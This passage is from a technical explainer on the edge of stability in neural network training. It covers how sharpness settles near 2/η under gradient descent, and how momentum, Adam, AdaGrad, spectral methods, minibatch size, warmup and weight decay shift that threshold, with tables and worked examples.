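This is the square of the steady swing in the earlier theory. Substituting it into the equation removes exactly the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. The smoothed path, which the paper calls the central flow, moves along the boundary of the region where sharpness is at most 2/η, lowering the loss. When sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

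The full version handles any number of eigenvalues at the threshold. In a vision transformer trained with a learning rate of 0.01, the top eigenvalue reached 200 at around step 2,900 and the second at around step 3,600, and the central flow held both there. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights, while gradient flow moved further and further from them. The central flow also predicted the size of the swings along each eigenvector, even where the individual swings looked erratic.

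The loss never rises along the central flow, which explains how training makes progress while the measured loss jumps up and down. But a checkpoint saves the weights from the actual path, partway through an oscillation. The loss and gradient there are larger than at the center, and much of the gradient points back across the valley.

In this description, the learning rate sets both the speed of training and the boundary of the region in which training takes place. Runs that followed the same path at first therefore separate when the one with the larger learning rate reaches its threshold. That run has lower sharpness because the constraint has led it to different weights, which may compute a different function or, as the two-weight network shows, the same one.

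The central flow is derived informally, and the evidence for it is experimental. Cohen and colleagues report that the flow becomes less accurate at large learning rates and that large loss spikes can also make it inaccurate. Such spikes, and errors from higher-order terms, were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

### How exact the rule is

On a fixed quadratic, the stability threshold is exact. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) ran gradient descent on a loss with curvature 1, for which the critical learning rate is 2. Gradient descent was stable at a learning rate of 2 and unstable at 2.01.

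They found a looser match in a neural network with five hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with full-batch gradient descent and cross-entropy. For each of five learning rates, they divided sharpness by the threshold and took the median ratio from when it first rose above 0.75 until it last fell below 0.75. The learning rates ran from 0.02 to 0.2, each larger than the last by the same factor, which gives the thresholds and approximate sharpness values below.

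| Learning rate | Threshold 2/η | Median ratio | Typical sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 100 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 0.036 | 56 | 1.13 | 64 |
| 0.063 | 32 | 1.25 | 39 |
| 0.112 | 18 | 1.48 | 26 |
| 0.200 | 10 | 1.62 | 16 |

Sharpness still falls as the learning rate rises, but more slowly than the rule predicts. Raising the learning rate tenfold lowered typical sharpness by a factor of about 5.6. The ratio below 1 at the lowest rate may be partly because some measurements were taken while sharpness was still rising toward the threshold.

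Differences in the loss function and in where sharpness is measured could explain why the plateaus of 2021 looked tighter. The tightest of them came from squared error, while Lee and Lee used cross-entropy. Damian and colleagues plot averages over two consecutive steps, and the central-flow paper reports eigenvalues at midpoints between steps. At the height of the burst in the two-weight run above, sharpness alternates between roughly 30 and 15 from one step to the next, so a single checkpoint could show either value.

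Lee and Lee offer another explanation. Sharpness is the curvature in the steepest direction, but the gradient usually has components along flatter directions too. What decides whether a step lowers the loss is the curvature along the step itself. Call this κ, averaged over the length of the step with more weight on its beginning. For gradient descent, the change in loss is exactly

ΔL = −η‖∇L‖²(1 − ½ηκ)

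The loss falls if κ is below 2/η and rises if κ is above it. When the gradient points along the top eigenvector and curvature hardly changes over the step, κ equals the sharpness. Otherwise, κ can be at 2/η while the sharpness is well above it. For example, at the highest learning rate in the table, a κ of 2/η would be about 62% of the sharpness.

Across the gradient descent runs, the median of κ divided by 2/η was 0.98, compared with 1.12 for sharpness. But the values Lee and Lee tabulate for these runs range from almost 0 to 0.99, so 2/η looks more like a ceiling for κ than a value that every run maintains. The difference between κ and sharpness was far larger for AdaGrad, an optimizer with a separate step size for each weight.

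The new ratio, κ, takes little compute because it needs only the gradient, the update and the resulting change in loss. In a timing test with Adam, it took about 5 milliseconds per step, while estimating the sharpness ratio took 110. However, κ is less useful for prediction because it is a restatement of how much the loss changed, so one has to run the training to know it.

### Why 2/η appears at all

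Litman derives the value 2/η from the same directional curvature κ. Let dₖ be the move that gradient descent makes at step k. Adding up the loss changes over K steps gives

Σ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − κₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_K)

where L₀ is the loss at the start and L_K the loss after K steps. This holds for any gradient descent run on a loss with continuous second derivatives. The right side cannot grow forever, because the loss has a lower limit. If a run keeps making sizable moves, the sum of ‖dₖ‖² does keep growing, and the average of κ, weighted by squared step length, has to approach 2/η unless the loss itself grows without limit.

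A second argument explains why κ cannot stay above 2/η. If the curvature along a move, averaged evenly over its length, exceeds 2/η by ε, the next move is at least 1 + ηε times as long. Moves cannot keep growing this way while the weights stay within a bounded region.

Litman then connects κ to the Hessian at an actual point. By the mean value theorem, the curvature along the move between two successive settings of the weights is exactly κ somewhere on the segment joining them. The largest eigenvalue at that point must be at least κ, since no direction has more curvature than the top eigenvector. This is only a lower bound, although the paper describes it as exact forcing of the Hessian eigenvalue. Sharpness must come close to 2/η or exceed it somewhere along the path, but the theorem sets no upper limit, so it is compatible with the ratio of 1.62.

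The identity also barely constrains the curvature in a run with a very small learning rate. Such a run follows gradient flow, and its squared step lengths sum to only about η times the total fall in loss. The two terms that determine the average of κ then nearly cancel, and the lower bound on curvature drops to around zero. So the theorem explains why the value is 2/η in runs whose steps remain large after most of the loss has gone. Why sharpness rises far enough to produce such runs is still a question about progressive sharpening.

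For full-batch gradient descent, the learning rate η gives a good first estimate of the final sharpness, 2/η, if the run reached that threshold and cross-entropy has not yet pulled the curvature down. With squared error, the estimate can be very close. In Lee and Lee's cross-entropy runs, typical sharpness was up to 62% above it. Litman's theorem supports 2/η as an average of curvature along the steps and as a level that sharpness must nearly reach at some point, but not as a prediction of the top eigenvalue at the last checkpoint.

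Correcting the estimate requires knowing the curvature along the steps as a fraction of the top curvature, and Lee and Lee prove that the learning rate and the sharpness do not determine this fraction. On a quadratic with eigenvalues 4 and 1, the fraction is 1 when the gradient points along the sharper direction and a quarter when it points along the flatter one. The gap between measured sharpness and 2/η therefore depends partly on the loss surface and on where the weights are. The gap still does not isolate what the network learned, because the ratio in the table rises from 0.90 to 1.62 when only the learning rate changes.

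## How momentum and adaptive optimizers change the cap

The threshold 2/η holds for plain gradient descent, but most people train networks with momentum or Adam. With momentum, sharpness still levels off, but at a different value. With Adam, a different measure of curvature levels off, so ordinary sharpness can keep rising after a run reaches its edge of stability.

### Thresholds with momentum

Take a loss with constant curvature along one direction, and suppose the weight jumps across the minimum at every step without getting closer or farther away. This steady swing marks the threshold. The gradient g changes sign at every step, so when standard momentum (also called Polyak or heavy-ball momentum) adds up past gradients, they partly cancel:

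g − βg + β²g − … = g/(1 + β)

With momentum β, each step of an oscillation is shorter by a factor of 1 + β than the same gradient would produce without momentum. The oscillation can persist only if the curvature is 1 + β times higher, which raises the threshold from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η.

Nesterov momentum counts the current gradient more heavily, so it takes longer steps when the weights swing back and forth, and its threshold is lower. Averaged momentum, the form inside Adam, multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β, which turns the sum into an exponential moving average (EMA). *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) lists the thresholds for all these forms. The table gives them for β = 0.9, both at a learning rate of 0.01 and at an effective learning rate of 0.01. The effective learning rate counts everything a gradient contributes to later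 steps.

| Optimizer | Threshold | At learning rate 0.01 | At effective rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 200 | 200 |
| Standard momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 | 3,800 |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) | 136 | 1,357 |
| Averaged (EMA) momentum | (2 + 2β)/(η(1 − β)) | 3,800 | 3,800 |

At the same nominal learning rate, the cap ranges from 136 to 3,800. Part of this spread comes from notation, since standard and averaged momentum are the same algorithm with the learning rate written differently. The rest is a real effect of momentum, which amplifies gradients that keep their direction and damps those that alternate. At equal effective rates, the cap on curvature for standard momentum is therefore 19 times that for gradient descent. This is consistent with the earlier comparison of ten optimizers, in which the edge of stability began at an effective rate about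 17 times higher with momentum of 0.9 than with plain SGD.

At a learning rate of 0.11, gradient descent cannot settle at any fit of the two-weight network with a target of 10, because even the flattest fit has a sharpness of 20, which is above its threshold. Standard momentum has a threshold of 34.5, so it can settle at fits with a sharpness below that. Nesterov momentum has a threshold of 12.3, so like gradient descent it cannot settle at any fit.

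The sharpness of larger networks stays fairly close to these thresholds. Lee and Lee measured it under both kinds of momentum in the same CIFAR-10 network where it hovered up to 62% above 2/η with gradient descent. Among runs that came near the edge, the median ratio of sharpness to threshold was 0.82 to 0.96 for standard momentum and 0.84 to 1.12 for Nesterov.

Sharpness may stay lower with standard momentum because the swings grow quickly once sharpness passes the threshold. When curvature is 10% above the threshold, the formulas in the 2022 paper imply that each swing is 20% larger than the last for gradient descent, 28% larger for Nesterov momentum and 77% larger for standard momentum. A run with standard momentum would reach a flatter region before its sharpness could hover above the threshold. Cohen and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

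The swing argument can fail for optimizers with more complicated memory. Lee and Lee also passed gradients through two moving averages in a row, with coefficients 0.4 and 0.7. On a loss with curvature 1, the argument gives a stability limit of 26.4 for the learning rate, but the optimizer became unstable at about 2.6, through a slower oscillation that takes seven or eight steps per cycle.

### Preconditioned sharpness

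Adam combines averaged momentum m with a preconditioner P, a set of positive numbers, one per weight, that divide the steps:

w ← w − ηP⁻¹m

Each entry of P is √ν plus a tiny constant, where ν is a running average of that weight's squared gradient:

ν ← β₂ν + (1 − β₂)g²

The coefficient β₂ sets how long this average remembers, roughly 1,000 steps at 0.999 and 10 steps at 0.9. Adam's momentum coefficient is β₁.

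Suppose for now that P is constant. If we multiply each weight by the square root of its entry in P, Adam becomes averaged momentum on the loss as a function of the rescaled weights. The averaged-momentum threshold then applies to the Hessian of that function, P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2). The largest eigenvalue of this Hessian is the preconditioned sharpness, and its threshold is 38/η when β₁ = 0.9.

At a learning rate of 0.001, this threshold on preconditioned sharpness is 38,000. That corresponds to a raw sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without rescaling) of 38 if every entry of P is 0.001, or 380 if every entry is 0.01. The cap on raw sharpness therefore depends on P.

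Cohen and colleagues tested the case of constant P with an optimizer they call frozen Adam. They took the values of ν from the middle of an Adam run and trained the same architecture from scratch with ν fixed at those values. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and leveled off, and the raw sharpness mostly stopped rising too.

In real Adam, P changes at every step, so the calculation is an approximation that holds over short stretches of training. The preconditioned sharpness still settled near the predicted threshold in full-batch training of a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, for a range of learning rates and values of β₁, and for β₂ from 0.9 to 0.999. The same happened with a convolutional network and two wide ResNets, which are image classifiers with many channels per layer.

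The exception was training at extremely small learning rates, where the preconditioned sharpness stayed below the threshold. When Cohen and colleagues froze ν partway through one such run, the preconditioned sharpness quickly rose to the threshold. The changing preconditioner had been keeping it lower, perhaps because momentum can produce large gradients even when the optimizer is stable.

### Why raw sharpness keeps rising under Adam

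Under real Adam, the raw sharpness often does not stop when the preconditioned sharpness does. Cohen and colleagues looked closely at 200 steps of a run with a learning rate of 0.00005, for which the threshold is 760,000. They found a repeating cycle:

1. While the preconditioned sharpness is below the threshold, progressive sharpening raises both it and the raw sharpness.
2. When the preconditioned sharpness crosses the threshold, the weights begin to swing along one direction, farther each time.
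3. The swings produce large gradients, which increase ν and therefore P.
4. The larger P shortens the steps and brings the preconditioned sharpness back below the threshold. The swings fade, and the cycle starts again at a higher raw sharpness.

At a larger learning rate, the cycle instead ended with the raw and preconditioned sharpness dropping together, which means the weights had moved to a flatter region, much as they do under gradient descent. Adam can thus restore stability by changing P or H, and how much it changes each depends on the training recipe.

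To test how training settings affect the final network, Cohen and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and stopped each run at a training loss of 0.1. Runs with smaller learning rates or smaller β₂ ended at sharper solutions, both in full-batch training and with batches of 4,096 images. The threshold alone could explain the learning-rate trend, since 38/η also rises as η falls. But it cannot explain the effect of β₂, which does not appear in it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a smaller β₂ lets the preconditioner adapt quickly enough to absorb the instability before the weights leave the sharp region.

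The two-weight network shows how little Adam's threshold restricts raw sharpness. Suppose the weights swing around a perfect fit and the output has a typical error r. The gradient is the error times (b, a), so the entries of P are about r|b| and r|a|, ignoring the tiny constant. The preconditioned sharpness at the fit is then

b²/(r|b|) + a²/(r|a|) = (|a| + |b|)/r

Setting this equal to 38/η gives r = η(|a| + |b|)/38. With a target of 10 and a learning rate of 0.001, the error is about 0.00017 around the fit a = b = √10, where the raw sharpness is 20. It is about 0.00029 around the fit a = 10 and b = 1, where the raw sharpness is 101. The threshold determines how far the error oscillates around each fit, but it doesn't rule out either one.

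### How the feedback works

The preconditioner's role is clearest on a quadratic, where the raw curvature never changes. RMSProp is Adam without momentum, and its threshold is 2/η. Suppose it minimizes ½λw² and the weight alternates between x and −x. The gradient has size λx, so √ν is also λx and every step has length η. Each step covers a distance of 2x, so x = η/2. The preconditioned curvature λ/√ν = 1/x is therefore 2/η, whether λ is 1 or 1,000.

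*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) describes this growth of ν as a second way to relieve excess sharpness, besides the self-stabilization that gradient descent relies on. If all weights share the same ν, RMSProp is stable up to a raw sharpness of about 2√ν/η. Doubling √ν doubles this limit and halves the size of each step.

Fong and Yang (2026) prove in *Adam at the Edge of Stability* that RMSProp keeps returning to the threshold on quadratics with a single curved direction, as long as the tiny constant in P is small enough. Below the threshold, the gradients shrink, so ν decays and the preconditioned curvature rises. The reverse happens above it. An adaptive optimizer can therefore reach its edge of stability without any progressive sharpening, so reaching the edge is weaker evidence about the loss surface than it is for gradient descent.

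The proofs are less complete with momentum. For Adam's default coefficients, they show that the preconditioned curvature cannot stay below about 99.5% of the threshold on these quadratics. From some special starting points, the swings shrink even though the preconditioned curvature stays above the threshold.

Fong and Yang argue that, on losses with many directions, the feedback controls the preconditioned curvature along the preconditioned gradient, which they call active curvature. It is the adaptive counterpart of the curvature along a gradient descent step. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using squared error and full batches. The table gives medians over the second half of training, scaled so that the threshold is 2.

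| β₁ | Learning rate | Preconditioned sharpness | Active curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 5.07 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 3.35 | 2.02 |

Active curvature stayed near the threshold in all three runs, while preconditioned sharpness did so only in the first. The two differ because preconditioned sharpness is the maximum preconditioned curvature over all directions, including those with almost no gradient. When a weight's gradient stays small, its ν decays and its preconditioned curvature rises, but the optimizer hardly changes the weight. Fong and Yang report similar behavior at the edge of stability in several other architectures, including GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, trained on full batches of 64 text sequences.

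In the central-flow paper, Cohen and colleagues extend their averaged description of gradient descent to RMSProp. They find that RMSProp's oscillations also steer the weights toward regions of lower raw curvature, where the optimizer can take larger steps. The raw sharpness of an RMSProp run thus depends on how strongly progressive sharpening raises it, how strongly this steering lowers it and how much ν has grown.

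Regis and Chewi add momentum to this kind of model. They represent two consecutive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod and follow its center, length and direction. They treat the momentum the same way because it oscillates with the weights, but they model ν as a smooth curve because squaring the gradient removes its changes of sign. In three networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the center of the rod stayed orders of magnitude closer to Adam's average path than a model without oscillations did. But the main tests used β₁ between 0.4 and 0.8, and the model becomes less accurate as momentum increases, so the evidence for it is weaker at the usual setting of 0.9.

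### How far AdaGrad departs from its threshold

AdaGrad adds up all past squared gradients instead of averaging recent ones, so its preconditioner can only grow. AdaGrad has no momentum, and its threshold for preconditioned sharpness is 2/η. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers at five learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1 and found that AdaGrad's preconditioned sharpness settled at or just above 2/η.

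Lee and Lee used the same architecture, dataset and range of learning rates and got a different result. The median ratios of preconditioned sharpness to threshold were 1.42, 1.56, 1.85, 4.05 and 21.07, from the lowest rate to the highest. In the same study, the median ratios for Adam were between 0.93 and 0.98. Fong and Yang also tested AdaGrad in their smaller network at a learning rate of 0.01 and found a ratio of 1.04.

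The factor of 21 comes from a single setting, and Lee and Lee caution that their pooled statistics for AdaGrad rest on few measurements. But the curvature along the steps was consistent across the two 2026 studies, within 2% of the threshold in all of Lee and Lee's AdaGrad runs and in Fong and Yang's. In the most extreme run, the curvature along the step was therefore about a twentieth of the largest preconditioned curvature. AdaGrad could train in that run because it moved mostly along flatter directions.

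For Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and a moderate learning rate, 38/η is a good estimate of the preconditioned sharpness in full-batch training. For AdaGrad, the estimate 2/η is less reliable, especially at high learning rates.

### Generalized sharpness for spectral descent and Muon

Some newer optimizers rescale the gradient of a whole weight matrix together instead of rescaling it separately for each weight. Muon takes the gradient of each layer's weight matrix, keeps its singular vectors and sets all its singular values, the factors by which it stretches those directions, to 1. This makes the step equally strong in every direction that the gradient covers. Spectral descent, a closely related method, also multiplies the result by a measure of the gradient's size.

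*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, by Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, defines a sharpness for such methods. Each method corresponds to a norm, a way of measuring the length of a weight change d. The generalized sharpness is the largest value of dᵀHd among changes of length at most 1, where H is the Hessian. With ordinary length, this is the top eigenvalue of H, and with length weighted by P, it is the preconditioned sharpness. For spectral descent, the length of d is the largest singular value of any layer's weight change.

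In the two-weight network, each layer is a 1-by-1 matrix, so a and b can each change by up to 1. The generalized sharpness at a perfect fit is then (|a| + |b|)². With a target of 10, the generalized sharpness is 40 and the ordinary sharpness is 20 at the balanced fit, but they are 121 and 101 at a = 10 and b = 1, so no fixed factor converts one to the other.

Islamov and colleagues ran full-batch spectral descent on a fully connected network for CIFAR-10 and a Transformer trained on Shakespeare's text. The generalized sharpness rose and then hovered around or above 2/η. They also tested a method that moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction determined by the sign of its gradient. When they ran this method on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the generalized sharpness settled near 2/η while the ordinary sharpness stayed well below. Someone who measured only the ordinary sharpness would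 wrongly conclude that this run had not reached the edge of stability.

The definition also covers Muon without momentum. This version drops the factor for the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is η divided by that size, and its threshold is 2/η multiplied by that size. The threshold therefore changes with the gradient during training. The generalized sharpness is harder to measure than an eigenvalue. For spectral descent it has no explicit formula, so Islamov and colleagues search for the maximum from several random starting points. The search can miss the true maximum, so each estimate is a lower bound.

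### Comparing Adam with momentum

A fair comparison of Adam and momentum requires similar training speeds, because the same learning rate has different effects in the two optimizers. Cohen and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with both optimizers at many learning rates. They plotted the raw sharpness of each solution against the number of steps needed to reach it. Slower runs ended sharper with either optimizer, but Adam's solutions were generally much sharper than momentum's at the same speed. Momentum at a small learning rate can still end sharper than Adam at a large one.

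A raw sharpness of 380 can be the cap for standard momentum with a learning rate of 0.01. Under Adam, the same value has no fixed relation to the learning rate, because the edge of stability also depends on the preconditioner. Comparing raw sharpness across the two optimizers therefore mixes a limit on the Hessian with a limit on the preconditioned Hessian. Raw sharpness may be higher under Adam only because its preconditioner grew, even if both networks compute the same function. Dividing raw sharpness for momentum and preconditioned sharpness for Adam by their respective thresholds puts the runs on a common scale, but ratios near 1 show only that both runs reached their edge of stability.

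## How batch size and the learning-rate schedule move curvature

The thresholds described so far apply most directly to full-batch training at a constant learning rate. Most networks train on minibatches, with a learning rate that rises during the first steps and falls toward the end. Both choices affect the final network's sharpness.

### Batch sharpness

Under SGD, sharpness usually stays below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2021 that sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value and that smaller batches and larger learning rates keep it lower. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) found another measure of curvature that does settle near 2/η.

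SGD computes each step from a minibatch B, which has its own loss, its own gradient g and its own Hessian H_B. Batch sharpness is

E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²]

where E stands for the average over random minibatches. It measures the curvature of a minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient, and minibatches with larger gradients count more.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there, whatever the batch size or learning rate. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower value, and smaller batches gave lower values.

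In the two-weight network, batch sharpness can be higher than the sharpness of the full-batch loss. Suppose there are two examples, with squared inputs of 0.5 and 1.5 and targets equal to 10 times the inputs. The average loss is still ½(ab − 10)², so the flattest fit still has a sharpness of 20. At that fit, the first example's loss has a curvature of 10 and the second's has a curvature of 30. At a learning rate of 0.09 the threshold is 22.2, so full-batch gradient descent is stable there. A step on the second example alone overshoots, leaving an error 1.7 times as large with the opposite sign. With batches of one example, the batch sharpness near this fit is 28, which is closer to 30 than to 10 because the second example has larger gradients.

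Andreyev and Beneventano prove that, to leading order, an average step lowers the loss of its own minibatch only if batch sharpness is below 2/η. They also state a theorem that, over a whole run on a quadratic, minibatch gradients grow exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin. The two-weight network suggests that this theorem needs further conditions. At a learning rate of 0.075, its batch sharpness of 28 exceeds the threshold of 26.7, yet the expected squared error near the fit falls by about 19% per step. The evidence that batch sharpness settles at 2/η is therefore mainly experimental.

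### Noise-driven and curvature-driven oscillation

SGD oscillates even where the loss is nearly flat, because gradients differ between minibatches and the steps do not shrink. This noise-driven oscillation has little to do with sharpness. Curvature-driven oscillation occurs when the curvature is too high for the learning rate and the steps overshoot, as at the edge of stability.

A measurement of 2/η does not always distinguish the two. Suppose each example has the loss ½(x − aᵢ)², with a different aᵢ for each. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so a learning rate of 0.1, with a threshold of 20, is far from unstable. The weight x still wanders around the minimum. Now take the ratio

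E[gᵀHg] / ‖∇L‖²

where H is the full-batch Hessian and ∇L the full-batch gradient. With long-run averages above and below the line, this ratio is exactly 20, or 2/η. The numerator includes the gradient noise and the denominator does not, so the ratio reflects how noisy the gradients are. Batch sharpness in this example is 1. In real networks, Andreyev and Beneventano found that the noise ratio stayed near 2/η for most of training, including the period when batch sharpness was still rising.

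Raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size partway through training can show whether noise or curvature drives a run's oscillation. If noise drives it, the swings become somewhat larger and settle again. If curvature drives it, the loss spikes and the weights move to a flatter region, which is called a catapult. In experiments, catapults followed only when the change came after batch sharpness had reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

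In the batch-size version of this test, reducing the batch size does not change the full training loss, so full-batch sharpness at the current weights stays the same. Batch sharpness jumps and a catapult follows, so full-batch sharpness cannot be the trigger. Catapults also occur occasionally without any change to the training recipe, when SGD happens to draw several unusually sharp minibatches in a row. A checkpoint saved just after one could therefore be flatter than its neighbors.

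### How far full-batch sharpness falls

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* offers a formula for the gap between sharpness and 2/η. It extends the self-stabilization theory of Damian and colleagues, in which δ is the weights' displacement along the top eigenvector and y is the sharpness minus 2/η. With minibatches, every step adds noise to the displacement:

δ ← −(1 + ηy)δ − ηζ

Here ζ is the gradient noise along the top eigenvector, with mean zero and variance σ². As before, sharpness stops rising when the average of δ² reaches 2α/G. The number α measures progressive sharpening, and G is the squared length of the sharpness gradient (written β earlier, a letter needed for momentum below). The noise now supplies part of δ², so the swings reach this size at a sharpness where they would otherwise die out. Requiring the average of δ² to stay the same from one step to the next gives

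gap = ηGσ² / (4α)

Averaging over b examples divides the noise variance by about b, so the gap should be proportional to 1/b.

The experiments used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, for which 2/η is 200.

| Network | Batch size | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | 50 | 190.8 |
| Fully connected, tanh | 1,000 | 207.4 |
| Fully connected, tanh | 5,000 (full batch) | 207.8 |
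| Convolutional | 50 | about 131 |
| Convolutional | 5,000 (full batch) | about 202 |

Going from full batches to batches of 50 lowered sharpness by 8% in the fully connected network and by 35% in the convolutional one, so no single correction for batch size would fit both.

In the fully connected network, the gap between SGD and full-batch training scaled as b^−1.27 and the noise variance as b^−1.21, both close to the predicted exponent of −1. The size of the gap that the formula predicts remains untested, because the theory needs the value of α on a smoother central path, where it should be positive, and α was often negative when measured at SGD's actual weights. At a batch size of 200, the gap shrank from 4.27 to 2.29 as the learning rate rose from 0.005 to 0.02. This is the opposite of what a quick reading of the formula suggests, probably because α and G change too.

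Some of Andreyev and Beneventano's results are hard to reconcile with this account. They plotted 2/η minus the final sharpness against batch size for several architectures and found no power law. Their use of 2/η as the baseline, rather than the measured full-batch sharpness, may explain part of the disagreement. They also compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the training examples kept sharpness well below 2/η, but adding Gaussian noise did not, whether the noise was equal in all directions or matched to each weight's gradient variance. They conclude that the curvature itself has to vary from batch to batch, whereas the formula contains only gradient noise. The Gaussian noise may have had too little variance along the top eigenvector to produce a visible gap, but neither study settles this.

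The batch sharpness measurements differ as well. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* reports a batch sharpness of about 183 at a batch size of 100, below the full-batch sharpness of about 200. Andreyev and Beneventano generally found batch sharpness to be higher than full-batch sharpness. *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, the newer study, weighted all minibatches equally, regardless of gradient size, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

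Batch size had almost no effect on final sharpness when training never reached the edge of stability. When the same convolutional network was trained with cross-entropy, its sharpness peaked at about 85 to 105, then fell to between 14 and 18 with full-batch training and with every batch size tested.

With Adam, preconditioned sharpness depends on batch size in a similar way. In a 2022 study, Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, at three batch sizes. Preconditioned sharpness almost reached the full-batch threshold with the largest batches, and stayed lower with smaller batches and with higher learning rates.

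### Momentum with small batches

With full batches, standard momentum raises the cap on sharpness. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum lowers it when batches are small. Batch sharpness leveled off near 2(1 − β)/η with small batches and near the full-batch momentum threshold with large ones. The table gives these levels for β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01.

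| Optimizer | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| SGD without momentum | 200 | 200 |
| Standard momentum | 20 | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | 20 | 136 |

Momentum damps full-batch oscillations because their gradients alternate in sign. The noise from independent minibatches does not alternate, so momentum accumulates it, and the optimizer then behaves like plain SGD at the effective learning rate, η/(1 − β).

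For a loss with one direction, Andreyev and colleagues derive the largest stable learning rate exactly:

1/η_max = h/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2h(1 − β))

Here h is the average curvature and s² is its variance across minibatches. The first term comes from the average curvature and shrinks as momentum increases, while the second comes from the variation between minibatches and grows. At the flattest fit of the two-weight network with two examples, h is 20 and, with batches of one example, s² is 100. Momentum of 0.9 raises the largest stable learning rate from 0.1 to 0.19 with full batches, but lowers it from 0.08 to 0.033 with batches of one.

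On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the small-batch level held for batches of up to about 16 examples. A broad transition separates the two extremes, and Andreyev and colleagues say much of practical CIFAR-10 training falls within it. Neither formula predicts the sharpness of those runs well.

They tested whether these levels mark real instability by changing the training settings partway through. In one run with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.004, they raised momentum from 0.9 to 0.95, which lowers the small-batch level from 50 to 25. The loss spiked, and batch sharpness then settled near the new level. They have no theorem linking batch sharpness directly to instability when momentum is used, and their experiments cover only small image classifiers.

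They also compared plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 with momentum of 0.9 at a learning rate of 0.001, so that both runs had the same effective learning rate. With batches of four examples, full-batch sharpness leveled off at about the same value in both. But the two runs took different paths, and their weights remained different. Matching sharpness is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

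### Changing the learning rate during training

If the learning rate holds sharpness down, lowering it should let sharpness rise again. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained a network by full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 2/200 until its sharpness leveled off at 200. At step 6,000 they cut the rate to 2/300. Sharpness immediately began to climb and leveled off at the new threshold of 300. The data, architecture and loss did not change, so the network still had a tendency to sharpen during the plateau at 200.

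The same experiment with minibatches shows that final full-batch sharpness under SGD also depends on the history of the run, not just on the final learning rate and batch size. When Andreyev and Beneventano lowered the learning rate partway through, batch sharpness dipped briefly, for reasons they could not explain, and then rose to the new 2/η. Full-batch sharpness also rose, but it leveled off below the value it reached in a run that used the smaller rate from the start. They used 32,000 images for these runs because sharpness rises again only if the network still has enough left to learn.

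Warmup, a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training, has the opposite effect. In a 2022 study, Cohen and colleagues used Adam to train transformers to translate English into German, raising the learning rate linearly to 0.001 over 40,000 steps. The full-batch threshold for preconditioned sharpness, 38/η, fell from 380,000 after 4,000 steps to 38,000 at the end of warmup. With batches of 10,240, preconditioned sharpness rose until it met the falling threshold and then followed it down. With batches of 1,024, it followed the same pattern slightly below the threshold. In a less stable version of the transformer, which normalizes its activations at a different point in each layer, preconditioned sharpness and the loss spiked late in warmup, and training failed.

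A checkpoint from the middle of warmup can therefore have much higher preconditioned sharpness than a later one from the same run. This drop does not show that the network has learned something simpler.

### Schedules and weight decay in a language model

Kalra and colleagues measured preconditioned sharpness throughout the training of a language model with about 100 million parameters. They trained it on web text with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights, using about a million tokens (word fragments) per step. The learning rate increased during warmup, stayed constant for a long stretch and then decayed. Preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the threshold during the constant phase and rose during the decay.

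They also worked out how weight decay changes the threshold. With a decay strength of γ, gradient descent multiplies the weights by 1 − ηγ at every step, besides subtracting the gradient term. Along a direction with curvature λ, the distance from the resting point is then multiplied by 1 − ηγ − ηλ. The threshold drops from 2/η to

2/η − γ

and for AdamW it becomes

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

The correction is tiny at common settings. With a learning rate of 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, it lowers the AdamW threshold from 38,000 to 37,998.

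Weight decay can still change sharpness substantially by moving the weights. In the two-weight network under gradient flow, it shrinks the imbalance a² − b² exponentially at rate 2γ. If training starts at the fit a = 10 and b = 1 with γ = 0.01, then after a training time of 100 the imbalance has dropped from 99 to about 13 and the sharpness from 101 to about 24. Over the same period, the output stays within about 0.1% of its target and the threshold hardly moves.

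### Critical sharpness and the update direction

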